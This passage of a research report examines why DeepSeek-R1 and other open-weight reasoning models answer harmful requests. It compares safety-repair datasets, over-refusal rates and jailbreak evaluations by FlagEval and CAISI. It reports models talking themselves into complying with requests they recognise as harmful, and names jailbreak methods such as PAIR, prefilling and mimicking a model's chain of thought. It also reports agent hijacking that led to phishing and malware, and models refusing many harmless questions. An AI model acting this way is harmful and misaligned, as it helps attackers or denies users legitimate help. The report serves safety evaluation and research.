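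SafeChain took 50,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and had the distilled 70B model answer each one five times. It kept the 40,000 prompts for which a classifier judged all five answers safe. This filter may explain why the gains were modest, because it removed the prompts that the 70B model sometimes got wrong, and a smaller model had the most to learn from those.

The team also trained on the same prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, which contain no chain of thought. This raised the 7B model's share of safe responses to StrongREJECT from 36.4% to 95.2%, compared with 53.4% for SafeChain. But it also cut the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 39.3% to 14.5%, while the score with SafeChain was 39.6%. A developer that cares mainly about reasoning would have good reason to avoid data like the GPT-3.5 answers.

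Wang and colleagues set out to build a smaller and better dataset. They gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. Borrowing from deliberative alignment, they gave R1 each instruction with a written policy for that type of harm and recorded its reasoning and answer. GPT-4o graded the results for safety, use of the right policy, and sound reasoning. The team then picked a balanced set of 1,000 from the 2,368 that got full marks on all three. Training an 8B model on this set took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards.

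In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also tried giving R1 written policies, but found that it sometimes bypassed them by reasoning that a harmful request belonged in a more lenient category. They switched to simply instructing R1 to refuse any clearly illegal or unethical request. After discarding responses without an explicit refusal, they had 15,000 examples, a third of them responses to jailbreak prompts.

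Each team gave the distilled 8B Llama model safety training, so their results are easiest to compare on that model. The starting scores differ because the teams used different settings and judges. RealSafe-R1's safety results are compliance scores from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| | SafeChain | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 40,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Harmless prompts among them | 55% | None | None |
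| Plain requests (StrongREJECT) | 46.6% → 62.3% safe | 59.1% → 100% safe | 0.36 → 0.00 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.8% → 62.8% safe | 53.2% → 92.8% safe | 0.71 → 0.25 |
| Maths (MATH-500) | 86.6% → 83.2% | 81.0% → 81.4% | 91.3% → 91.7% |
| Harmless questions refused (XSTest) | 6.8% → 0.4% | About 31% after repair | 6.8% → 35.6% |

The XSTest figures for SafeChain come from Zhang and colleagues, and the one for STAR-1 is an average over two models.

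The additional safety training reduced reasoning ability only slightly. Across five model sizes, STAR-1 raised the share of safe answers by an average of 40 percentage points and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1. Zhang and colleagues report that RealSafe-R1 slightly raised the average general score of most models, but that average includes a truthfulness test, where refusal training might well help. On the maths, science and coding tests alone, four of the five models lost about one to two points, and the 14B model gained one.

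The main drawback was an increase in over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues call the increase "slight", which is hard to reconcile with their results. Their repaired 7B model refused 88.8% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 8.4%, and would be useless as a general assistant. Larger models did better, but the 32B version still refused 18.8%, up from 4.8%. One of the questions it refused was how best to carry out a risky plan.

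The obvious cause of over-refusal is that RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 contain only harmful prompts, so a model can do well in training by refusing everything that looks suspicious. SafeChain, which is more than half harmless prompts, reduced over-refusal. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 915 harmless questions that resembled the harmful ones. Their models then answered 78.1% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 68.9%, but gave safe answers to 90.3% of harmful prompts, down from 94.0%. This is a better balance, but the models still refused about a fifth of the harmless questions.

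### Do the repairs survive jailbreaks?

A small amount of safety training can protect a model against some jailbreaks. Training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples raised the average share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 55% to 90%, compared with 57% to 73% for the ordinary Instruct models. That is a large gain for so few examples. However, WildJailbreak is a fixed list of prompts, so it doesn't test against an attacker who tries something else after a refusal.

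Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test with PAIR, an automated attack in which a second language model keeps revising the request. Of the three teams' tests, this was the closest to Cisco's attack on R1. The 32B model's compliance score fell from 0.73 to 0.27, but the attack still often worked. Against a persuasion technique that misrepresents the purpose of the request, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.10. SafeChain gave almost no protection from PAIR, lowering the 8B model's score only from 0.71 to 0.68.

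Some of RealSafe-R1's resistance to jailbreaks comes from over-refusal, since a model that refuses almost anything suspicious will also refuse most jailbreaks. The two smallest models had the lowest scores under PAIR, 0.02 and 0.11, but they also refused 72.0% and 88.8% of the harmless questions. The 14B and 32B models, which were more usable, scored 0.15 and 0.27.

The repaired 32B model was also less reliable at refusing real users' harmful prompts than the benchmark's plain ones. It fully complied with 31.8% of harmful prompts taken from ChatGPT conversations, down from 49.8% before the repair. None of the teams reported results for prefilling, which later bypassed the refusals of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

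### A matter of priority or of means?

DeepSeek seems to have had the means to train R1 to refuse plain harmful requests, but not to have made it a priority. The extra training would have taken little compute. Going through STAR-1 five times means processing 5,000 examples, counting repeats, while DeepSeek's second fine-tuning processed at least 1.6 million. Adding STAR-1 would have increased that total by about 0.3%, and adding RealSafe-R1 by less than 1%.

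DeepSeek could also have used R1 itself to write the safety training examples. Zhang and colleagues noticed that R1 often recognises a risk in its chain of thought and then complies anyway. When asked how to hold a large event without the police finding out, it considered the legal and ethical problems and then gave the advice. R1 had not been clearly taught what to do after spotting a problem, and a single paragraph of instructions was enough for it to produce thousands of refusals.

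SafeChain provides further evidence that even the distilled models already had the ability to refuse. When Jiang and colleagues forced the models to skip their chain of thought, the 7B model's share of safe responses to plain requests rose from 36.4% to 99.7% without any training. DeepSeek left the chain of thought out of some simple examples in its fine-tuning data. If those examples included refusals, the models may have learned to refuse mainly when they weren't reasoning, but nobody has checked this.

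Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples could have such a large effect, even though R1 had probably already been trained on at least as many harmful questions through reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning gives the model complete refusals to imitate. Reinforcement learning can only favour the better of the model's own attempts, so it has little to work with if all 16 attempts at a question comply in much the same way. A few thousand written refusals before the final stage might have made the safety reward more effective.

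There are good reasons not to blame DeepSeek's priorities alone. All three repairs were on distilled models, which had missed R1's final training stage, rather than on the full R1. The repairs also took more skill than the size of the datasets suggests. SafeChain had 40 times as many examples as STAR-1 and achieved much less, training on GPT-3.5's refusals ruined the models' coding, and RealSafe-R1 made small models refuse nearly everything. DeepSeek could not have read any of these papers before it released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI's method had been public for only a month by then.

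DeepSeek no longer had that excuse when it updated R1 in late May, because all three datasets had been public for weeks. The new version still gave harmful answers to 30% of FlagEval's plain prompts. A year later, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain request that FAR.AI made, so the company could evidently fix this part of the problem once it chose to. But the same model complied with nearly every jailbreak, and none of the repair experiments offers an easy solution to that.

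## Does training a model to reason weaken its refusals?

Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals, but not always. How much depends on the training method and on whether any of the examples teach the model to reason about safety. Some of the models that refuse most reliably are reasoning models, so DeepSeek's modest safety effort matters more than it would if reasoning training ruined refusals for every developer.

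### DeepSeek-V3 against DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model but made only R1 a reasoning model. For the safety report in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company tested both without its filter. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses. The HarmBench figures are 100 minus DeepSeek's safety scores.

| Test | V3 | R1 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house questions, asked plainly | 17.6% | 25.2% | +7.6 |
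| – discrimination | 20.3% | 19.7% | −0.6 |
| – illegal behaviour | 17.3% | 28.9% | +11.6 |
| – harmful behaviour | 17.5% | 32.5% | +15.0 |
| – ethical issues | 13.1% | 16.9% | +3.8 |
| In-house questions with a jailbreak | 36.4% | 85.9% | +49.5 |
| HarmBench, R1's chain of thought hidden | 33.0% | 42.0% | +9.0 |
| HarmBench, R1's chain of thought visible | 33.0% | 65.0% | +32.0 |

The 49.5-point difference under jailbreaks must come from how DeepSeek trained the two models after the base stage. Filtering and the release of the weights can't explain it, because neither model had a filter and anyone can download both.

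The size of the difference is much less certain. When Marjanović and colleagues used jailbreaks that R1 had written, R1's rate of harmful answers was only 6.5 percentage points above V3's. V3 resisted most of DeepSeek's ready-made templates but only about a third of R1's cover stories. Testing with templates alone therefore greatly overstates V3's robustness.

R1 was safer than V3 in some tests. It refused more questions in China Unicom's Chinese-language test. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 responded safely to 51.6% of 5,694 English prompts based on government regulations and company policies, compared with 38.8% for V3. V3 was safer in cybersecurity. R1 responded safely to 7.4% of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 14.6% for V3, and to 49.6% of requests to misuse a tool that runs code, compared with 82.2% for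 V3.

The Chinese result has another possible explanation. Marjanović and colleagues noticed that R1 often wrote no chain of thought when they asked it cultural questions in Chinese. If it also wrote none in the safety test, that test partly measured R1 without its reasoning.

Comparing V3 with R1 also can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the two models differ in their safety training too. DeepSeek started R1's last round of fine-tuning from the base model, so R1 didn't inherit V3's refusal training.

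### The same model before and after

A better test is to take a model that already refuses harmful requests, train it to reason, and make the same requests again. Developers teach reasoning by reinforcement learning or by imitation, which means fine-tuning on chains of thought that another model has written. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using 1,418 harmful prompts. The rates below, calculated from its results, are for models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

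| Version | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 9.8% |
| After reinforcement learning on maths | 13.8% |
| After imitation (OpenThinker) | 25.0% |
| After imitation (s1.1) | 44.1% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves safety. Across six models, it lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 3.2 points, while imitation raised it by 24.8. The average overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning because the decrease came entirely from two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that already gave harmful answers to about 60% of the prompts. In the other four models, the rate rose by between 0.6 and 4 points, which is still small compared with the increases of 15 and 34 points from imitation.

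The result for s1.1 is well supported. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model with a different judge and found that its rate of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4% after reasoning training. Cho and colleagues measured a rise from 9.9% to 50.3% on prompts from the same collection. Not all of these answers are dangerous, since one example in *Safety Tax* is a reply to a question about the "f word" in Spanish.

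They report a similar rise, from 16.7% to 50.7%, for DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. That comparison is less useful because they treat Qwen's Instruct model as the distilled model's starting point, whereas DeepSeek started from the base version.

Training Qwen2.5 on only 1,000 worked problems produced the reasoning model s1.1, and such data needn't contain anything harmful. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the same kind of weakening in refusals, using 10,000 reasoning examples distilled from a DeepSeek model. A keyword search flagged 146 of these examples, and nearly all of those were science questions that mention ricin.

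Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why reinforcement learning should do less damage. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt x by following any of several paths of reasoning, r. After ideal training, the probability of each path is

p*(r | x) = p_ref(r | x) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where p_ref is the path's probability before training, g(r) is its chance of earning the reward, β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore favours paths that lead to correct answers. If safe and unsafe paths are equally likely to earn the reward, their proportions stay the same. A maths reward pays nothing for either refusing or writing malware, so it gives the model no reason to change how it handles such requests.

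This argument treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for maths and malware, so training on one can change how it responds to the other. The penalty was also looser in R1's training than the formula suggests, because DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Over thousands of steps, R1 could move a long way from where it started.

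Some experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can also weaken refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested a range of reasoning models on the 313 harmful prompts of StrongREJECT. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of the prompts, while the reasoning versions complied with 60% to 95%. Yong and Bach describe some of these reasoning versions as trained only by reinforcement learning. Their results may differ from those of Cho and colleagues partly because of scoring. Yong and Bach set their threshold at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5, so a mildly harmful answer could count as a failure. The evidence that imitation training weakens refusals is strong, but the evidence on reinforcement learning remains mixed.

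### Talking itself into it

Yong and Bach found that reasoning models sometimes assume an innocent purpose for a harmful request and then comply. Asked for a strategy to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model assumed, with no basis in the request, that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then helped. Other models decided that a question was hypothetical or meant for a story. This differs from the explanation researchers have often given for lost refusals, which is that fine-tuning can make a model forget what it learned earlier.

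Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the excuse that an attacker would otherwise have to write. In more than 85% of these cases, the chain of thought recognised that the request was harmful. When the researchers asked whether each prompt was safe, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. They could still identify harm but no longer acted on that judgement. The behaviour didn't come from copying training examples, since s1.1's training data contained none of the common excuses.

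To test whether the excuses cause compliance, Yong and Bach examined s1.1's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They identified one pattern associated with complying and another associated with judging a request harmful, and measured each. For 102 examples, they kept the model's reasoning up to the excuse and regenerated that sentence until it contained no excuse. The original excuses raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9, while the replacements changed them by 0.2 or less. When they shifted the activations back towards the harmfulness pattern after an excuse, the model refused more often.

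However, excuses are only part of the problem, since they appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. Training had also made s1.1 more willing to comply before it wrote any reasoning, as its compliance measure was already high at the end of the user's prompt.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) places the failure later. The study trained a simple detector to measure a model's intention to refuse from its activations. In many poorly aligned reasoning models, this intention stayed strong throughout the chain of thought, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. The study traced part of the drop to a small number of attention heads, which carry information between tokens.

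If they are right, better arguments in the reasoning chain may not help much, because the model's tendency to refuse can disappear after the arguments end. Both failures could occur, perhaps in different models. *HarmThoughts* (2026) should make this easier to study. It labels each sentence in harmful chains from four open-weight models, including two distilled versions of R1, by whether it moves towards or away from compliance.

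### Harm in the chain of thought

A reasoning model can also write something harmful in its chain of thought and then give a guarded answer. When DeepSeek included R1's chain of thought in its HarmBench scoring, R1 and V3 differed by 32 points. The chain of thought accounted for 23 of those points and R1's answers for the other 9.

Jiang and colleagues rated the safety of the reasoning chains and final answers of R1 and its distilled models separately. On plain requests, 22.4% of responses had an unsafe chain and a safe answer, while only 1.7% had a safe chain and an unsafe answer. The answer was unsafe 61% of the time after an unsafe chain, compared with 4% after a safe one. Filtering on the chain could therefore catch many unsafe answers before they appear.

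Whether to score the chain of thought depends on who can read it. Someone running R1 at home can read all of it, so harmful instructions there are as useful as those in the answer. OpenAI doesn't show users the full chains of its o-series models. Comparing o1's score with an R1 score that includes its chain of thought is a fair way to compare what users can obtain, but it exaggerates the difference between the models' answers.

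The same uncertainty affects the 49.5-point gap under jailbreaks. In describing that test, DeepSeek doesn't say whether the judge saw R1's chain of thought. If it did, some of the gap may come from the chain of thought rather than the answers. That can't explain Yong and Bach's before-and-after results, because they judged only the final answers.

### More capable help

Even if reasoning training didn't change how often a model refuses, it could make each unsafe answer more harmful. Zhou and colleagues compared R1 with V3, and the distilled 70B model with Llama 3.3, from which DeepSeek made it. On harmful questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely, the reasoning model's answers scored higher for helpfulness. The scores came from two models trained to rate answers in general, so they don't prove that the instructions in those answers would work.

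In another test, each model was asked to deceive a second model over several messages, as a fraudster might. R1 and V3 both attempted the deception in all 200 conversations, so an attack success rate would show no difference between them. But R1 scored higher for persuasion, rapport and argument, averaging 2.89 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.17 for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, averaged 0.15 because it refused to take part in 95% of the conversations.

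### Turning the reasoning off

If the chain of thought leads a model to comply, removing it should restore some refusals. Jiang and colleagues tested this by making the distilled models start with an empty chain. They also forced the models to keep thinking whenever they were about to stop, up to ten times or 10,000 tokens. The table gives the share of safe responses.

| Model and request | Normal chain | No chain | Longer chain |
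|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain | 36.4% | 99.7% | 42.2% |
| 14B, plain | 42.8% | 99.7% | 73.2% |
| 70B, plain | 55.3% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| 7B, jailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| 14B, jailbreak | 54.8% | 97.6% | 57.6% |
| 70B, jailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 73.6% |

Models give unsafe responses much less often when they answer without a chain of thought, even under jailbreaks. Part of the improvement may arise because the judge no longer sees a chain that it could mark as unsafe. But more than a third of the answers to plain requests were unsafe even when judged without their chains, so most of the improvement must be real. Yong and Bach's explanation is that a model can't persuade itself to comply if it doesn't reason first.

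In the last column, where every chain was forced to run for thousands of tokens, every model became safer, and the 70B model improved by more than 30 points on plain requests. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that reasoning weakens refusals, because more reasoning should then have made the models less safe. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a longer chain gives the model a chance to reconsider an unsafe line of thought. However, forcing every chain to be this long would take a lot of compute, and it did little against jailbreaks.

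Turning reasoning on often helps newer models refuse harmful requests. In a 2026 test of models from several developers, reasoning cut the failure rate of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 under one jailbreak from 99.4% to 23.5%, although some other models did no better or got worse.

### What the reasoning was trained on

Jiang and colleagues tested several models, including two open-weight reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's QwQ and NovaSky's Sky-T1. QwQ responded safely to 97.1% of plain harmful requests and Sky-T1 to 51.4%. Because both models have the same base and reason at length, the difference must come from how their developers trained them. The gap was smaller under jailbreaks, where the rates were 64.0% for QwQ and 50.4% for Sky-T1.

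OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a written safety policy. o3-mini did far better than R1 on all four safety tests that Zhou and colleagues ran with harmful requests, although OpenAI's filter may have helped.

Very little safety data may be needed to keep reasoning training from weakening refusals. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 from the beginning, adding 50 examples from STAR-1, the safety dataset by Wang and colleagues, to its 1,000 reasoning problems. The new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as the original. In about 37% of its safe responses, the model still gave an excuse for complying but refused anyway.

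Safety training can reduce accuracy more when it comes after the reasoning training. Huang and colleagues call this loss the "safety tax". They fine-tuned s1.1 on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The rate of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on maths and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the original model scored before reasoning training. With 1,000 examples from SafeChain, which include full chains of thought, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers were still harmful. Training another reasoning model, LIMO, on the SafeChain examples reduced its accuracy on science questions by 8 points and didn't make its answers any safer.

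Huang and colleagues seem too pessimistic in suspecting that some such trade-off is unavoidable when safety training comes second. Wang and colleagues also added safety training afterwards, with little loss of reasoning ability. The short thoughts aren't necessarily the cause either, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter chains improved the trade-off. Repetition is a more likely cause, since a model trained on the same canned thought 1,000 times may learn to stop reasoning on all problems, including maths.

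Newer methods try to avoid this by changing how the model reasons about a harmful request. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusing, has it write its own safety reasoning, and trains it on the results, so that the examples resemble its usual reasoning. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the structure of the reasoning and reports strong improvements from training on 1,000 examples that alter that structure.

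Reasoning training therefore poorly explains why R1 answers harmful requests made without a jailbreak. Its role is less clear for jailbreaks, since even QwQ gave unsafe responses to more than a third of them. DeepSeek could measure reasoning training's contribution by running its jailbreak test on the intermediate versions of R1, whose coding scores it has already published.

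## How do open-weight models compare when none of them has a filter?

Open-weight models come without a filter, yet some answer most harmful requests that use a jailbreak while others refuse nearly all of them. This variation suggests that the missing filter is not the main reason for R1's poor results.

The tests from early 2025 couldn't settle how open-weight models compare without a filter. In the Montreal team's test, Gemma 2 refused almost every plain request but did no better than R1 on disguised ones, and 96% of Cisco's attacks on Llama 3.1 405B succeeded. Perhaps no open-weight model could withstand a jailbreak.

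In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They are a good test case because they come from a company whose API-served models refuse harmful requests well, but anyone can run them without OpenAI's filter.

### How gpt-oss compares with R1 and with OpenAI's own API models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares both models with o4-mini, OpenAI's API-served reasoning model. On OpenAI's standard set of prohibited requests, which includes hateful content and illicit advice, the gpt-oss models generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini. On a harder set, made up largely of longer conversations that resemble real use, they tended to score much higher than o4-mini. On requests about illicit or violent acts, the smaller model scored below o4-mini but above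 GPT-4o.

In this test, gpt-oss refused about as well as o4-mini, and it hardly matters whether OpenAI was running a filter around o4-mini. If it was, gpt-oss matched a filtered model; if not, an open-weight model and a closed model from the same developer refuse about equally well. The bigger problem is that OpenAI wrote the test and wanted a good result.

*FlagEval Findings Report*, from Peking University and the Beijing AI research institute BAAI, provides an outside check. The researchers gave the same 120 plain requests and 96 jailbreak prompts to a wide range of models. Open-source language models wrote the jailbreak prompts based on known tactics, and the researchers discarded any that were off topic or low-risk. The judge scored refusals zero and other answers on how specific and convincing they were. All the models below had reasoning turned on.

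| Model | Access | Plain requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open-weight | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (Microsoft) | Open-weight | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (Alibaba) | Open-weight | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version (Alibaba) | Open-weight | 9.2% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open-weight | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open-weight | 30.0% | 39.6% |
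| Qwen3-235B, first version (Alibaba) | Open-weight | 30.0% | 63.5% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | API-served | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | API-served | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | API-served | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | API-served | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Grok-3-mini (xAI) | API-served | 50.0% | 76.0% |

The open-weight models range from 0% to 63.5% under jailbreaks, and the API-served models from 0% to 76%, so whether a model is open-weight is a very weak predictor of how it will do on this test.

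The figures for gpt-oss-120b are for medium reasoning effort, but its jailbreak rate was also zero at low and high effort. Zero out of 96 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.8% on prompts of this kind. R1-0528 gave harmful answers to 38 of the 96, so chance can't account for the difference.

A filter might still account for some of the difference. The FlagEval team ran most models through official APIs and ran DeepSeek's models through both DeepSeek's own service and other hosts, so some of the open-weight models may have had a filter. If the DeepSeek and Qwen models did, they would be even weaker on their own than the table suggests. A host's filter could in principle have produced gpt-oss's zero.

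The chains of thought make it less likely that a filter was blocking requests before they reached gpt-oss-120b, because a blocked request leaves no reasoning to read. GPT-4.1-mini read the models' reasoning on the plain requests and judged that gpt-oss-120b had recognised the request as controversial every time, so the model was evidently handling these requests itself. R1-0528 also recognised the controversy every time, but 31.9% of its answers contained enough detail to help with a harmful activity, compared with 5.0% for gpt-oss-120b.

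Lack of skill doesn't explain gpt-oss's refusals of cybercrime requests either. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that gpt-oss solved 49.5% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while R1-0528 solved 35.5%. R1-0528 did better on graduate-level science questions, so the same may not be true of refusals in chemistry or biology.

### The US government's 94% and 8%

On 30 September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

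*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by an official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with acts such as hijacking webcams and running romance-investment frauds, and that comparable American models refused nearly all of them. These requests were more clearly ones a model should refuse than those in many other tests.

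CAISI's announcement gives a single figure for the US models, 8%, and none for gpt-oss alone, the only one of the four that anyone can download. The pooled figure still limits how high gpt-oss's rate could be. If it is a simple average over all four models, gpt-oss complied with at most 4 × 8% = 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. That is about a third of R1-0528's rate. If CAISI averaged over fewer models and gpt-oss was among them, the limit is lower.

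Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, instead gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. CAISI's 94% falls just below the DeepSeek range, and Ticong doesn't explain whether the ranges cover different models or different types of request. If they cover different models, gpt-oss complied with no more than 12% of requests.

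The weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 aren't public, so Ticong is very likely wrong that CAISI ran all the models from local weights rather than through their vendors' APIs. If CAISI used APIs for these three, as it did for American models in a later assessment, the companies' filters may have contributed to the 8%. Only the comparison between R1-0528 and gpt-oss would avoid this problem.

CAISI's 94% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 is also far above the 39.6% that FlagEval measured, probably because the two tests used different jailbreaks and requests. In both tests, R1-0528 did far worse than OpenAI's models.

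CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. This weakness differs from failing to refuse a harmful request because the user has asked for nothing harmful, but in both cases the model does something it should have declined to do.

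### Politics and the CAISI report

The Commerce Department presented the evaluation as a victory. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and says that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation stems from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. According to the Just Security article, CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the department for months.

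Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the CAISI report a "political hit piece". Some of the essay attacks claims about spyware and hidden backdoors, which have no bearing on refusals. Its more relevant complaints are that CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce and left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. Hartford thinks including them would have shown a weakness of open models in general rather than of DeepSeek.

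The complaint about private benchmarks is fair, and the one about missing models is partly right. Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, so a wider selection would have made DeepSeek look less unusual. But CAISI included an open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and FlagEval's results for gpt-oss, Phi-4 and the newer Qwen models are evidence against a weakness that all open models share. The FlagEval researchers work in Beijing and had no obvious reason to favor OpenAI.

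Hartford, who openly makes and publishes uncensored models, doesn't dispute that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak. He attributes this to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training, an explanation that concerns the developer rather than open weights.

### Stronger attacks on gpt-oss

FlagEval's result of zero doesn't prove that gpt-oss can't be jailbroken, because the test used a fixed list of jailbreaks and nobody adjusted them when they failed. Hartford says gpt-oss-120b is "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but offers no evidence.

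Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago's XLab, got harmful answers from gpt-oss-20b with an attack that imitates the style of the model's own chain of thought. Many of the successful answers were short, and the model's reasoning often included an explicit plan to keep them short. The researchers believe that an attacker who wants detailed instructions must also overcome an internal "be brief on taboo topics" heuristic. An attack success rate that counts any compliant answer would not distinguish short answers from detailed ones.

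They attacked gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, which OpenAI found weaker on illicit and violent requests. It also failed about a quarter of AVID's future-tense trials, though the measure was crude. These results don't show how the 120-billion-parameter model would respond to the same attacks.

The evidence so far supports the claim that gpt-oss resists ordinary, ready-made jailbreaks much better than R1 does, but it doesn't show how much of that advantage would remain against a determined attacker. An adaptive attack like Cisco's, run on both models under the same conditions, would settle this, but Cisco ran its test six months before gpt-oss existed.

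### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

If open-weight models differ only because American developers train for refusal and Chinese ones don't, the Chinese models should resemble each other. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the best evidence on this because it describes how CAISI hosted each model. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers. It added no filter to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, so that they would behave as they do when self-hosted. The American models in the safeguard tests ran with their companies' filters on.

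CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It gave each model the requests plainly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The jailbreak often made its answers less detailed, judging by how many relevant keywords they contained.

This is a demanding test for a model without a filter, since each model faced the attack that worked best against it. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. That caution is sensible because the test used only 30 requests. Still, a real difference between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would not be surprising, since a public jailbreak overcame DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals almost completely in FAR.AI's test two months earlier.

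On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 again answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. The American models had filters, some of them including classifiers built for a specific subject. The difference among the Chinese models must come from the models themselves, but the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models could come from training, filters or both.

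GLM-5.2's refusals also depended heavily on how a request was framed. It turned down most requests with an openly criminal purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten technical tasks from ExploitBench that didn't mention a crime. In each task, the model receives a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a known vulnerability and has up to 300 messages to build a working exploit.

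*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, reports the same behaviour in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The institutes published the assessment on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so they presumably tested a hosted copy. If the host had a filter, it didn't prevent the work either.

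It is debatable whether this counts as a failure of refusal. Security researchers build exploits to show that a vulnerability matters, and a model that always declined would be useless for this work. The potential harm depends on how capable the model is. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a small corporate network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

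The institutes switched off the American models' filters in that assessment to reduce refusals and measure the models' full ability, so the scores can't be used to compare refusals. Their decision suggests that, for this kind of work, many of the refusals come from the filter, which a downloaded K3 doesn't have.

Two other CAISI evaluations of Chinese models report no tests of harmful requests. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model that Moonshot released in November 2025, covers capability, political censorship and downloads. The model echoed about 26% of the Chinese government's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, but this doesn't measure whether it would help with malware. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 covers only capability and cost.

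### How much depends on the developer?

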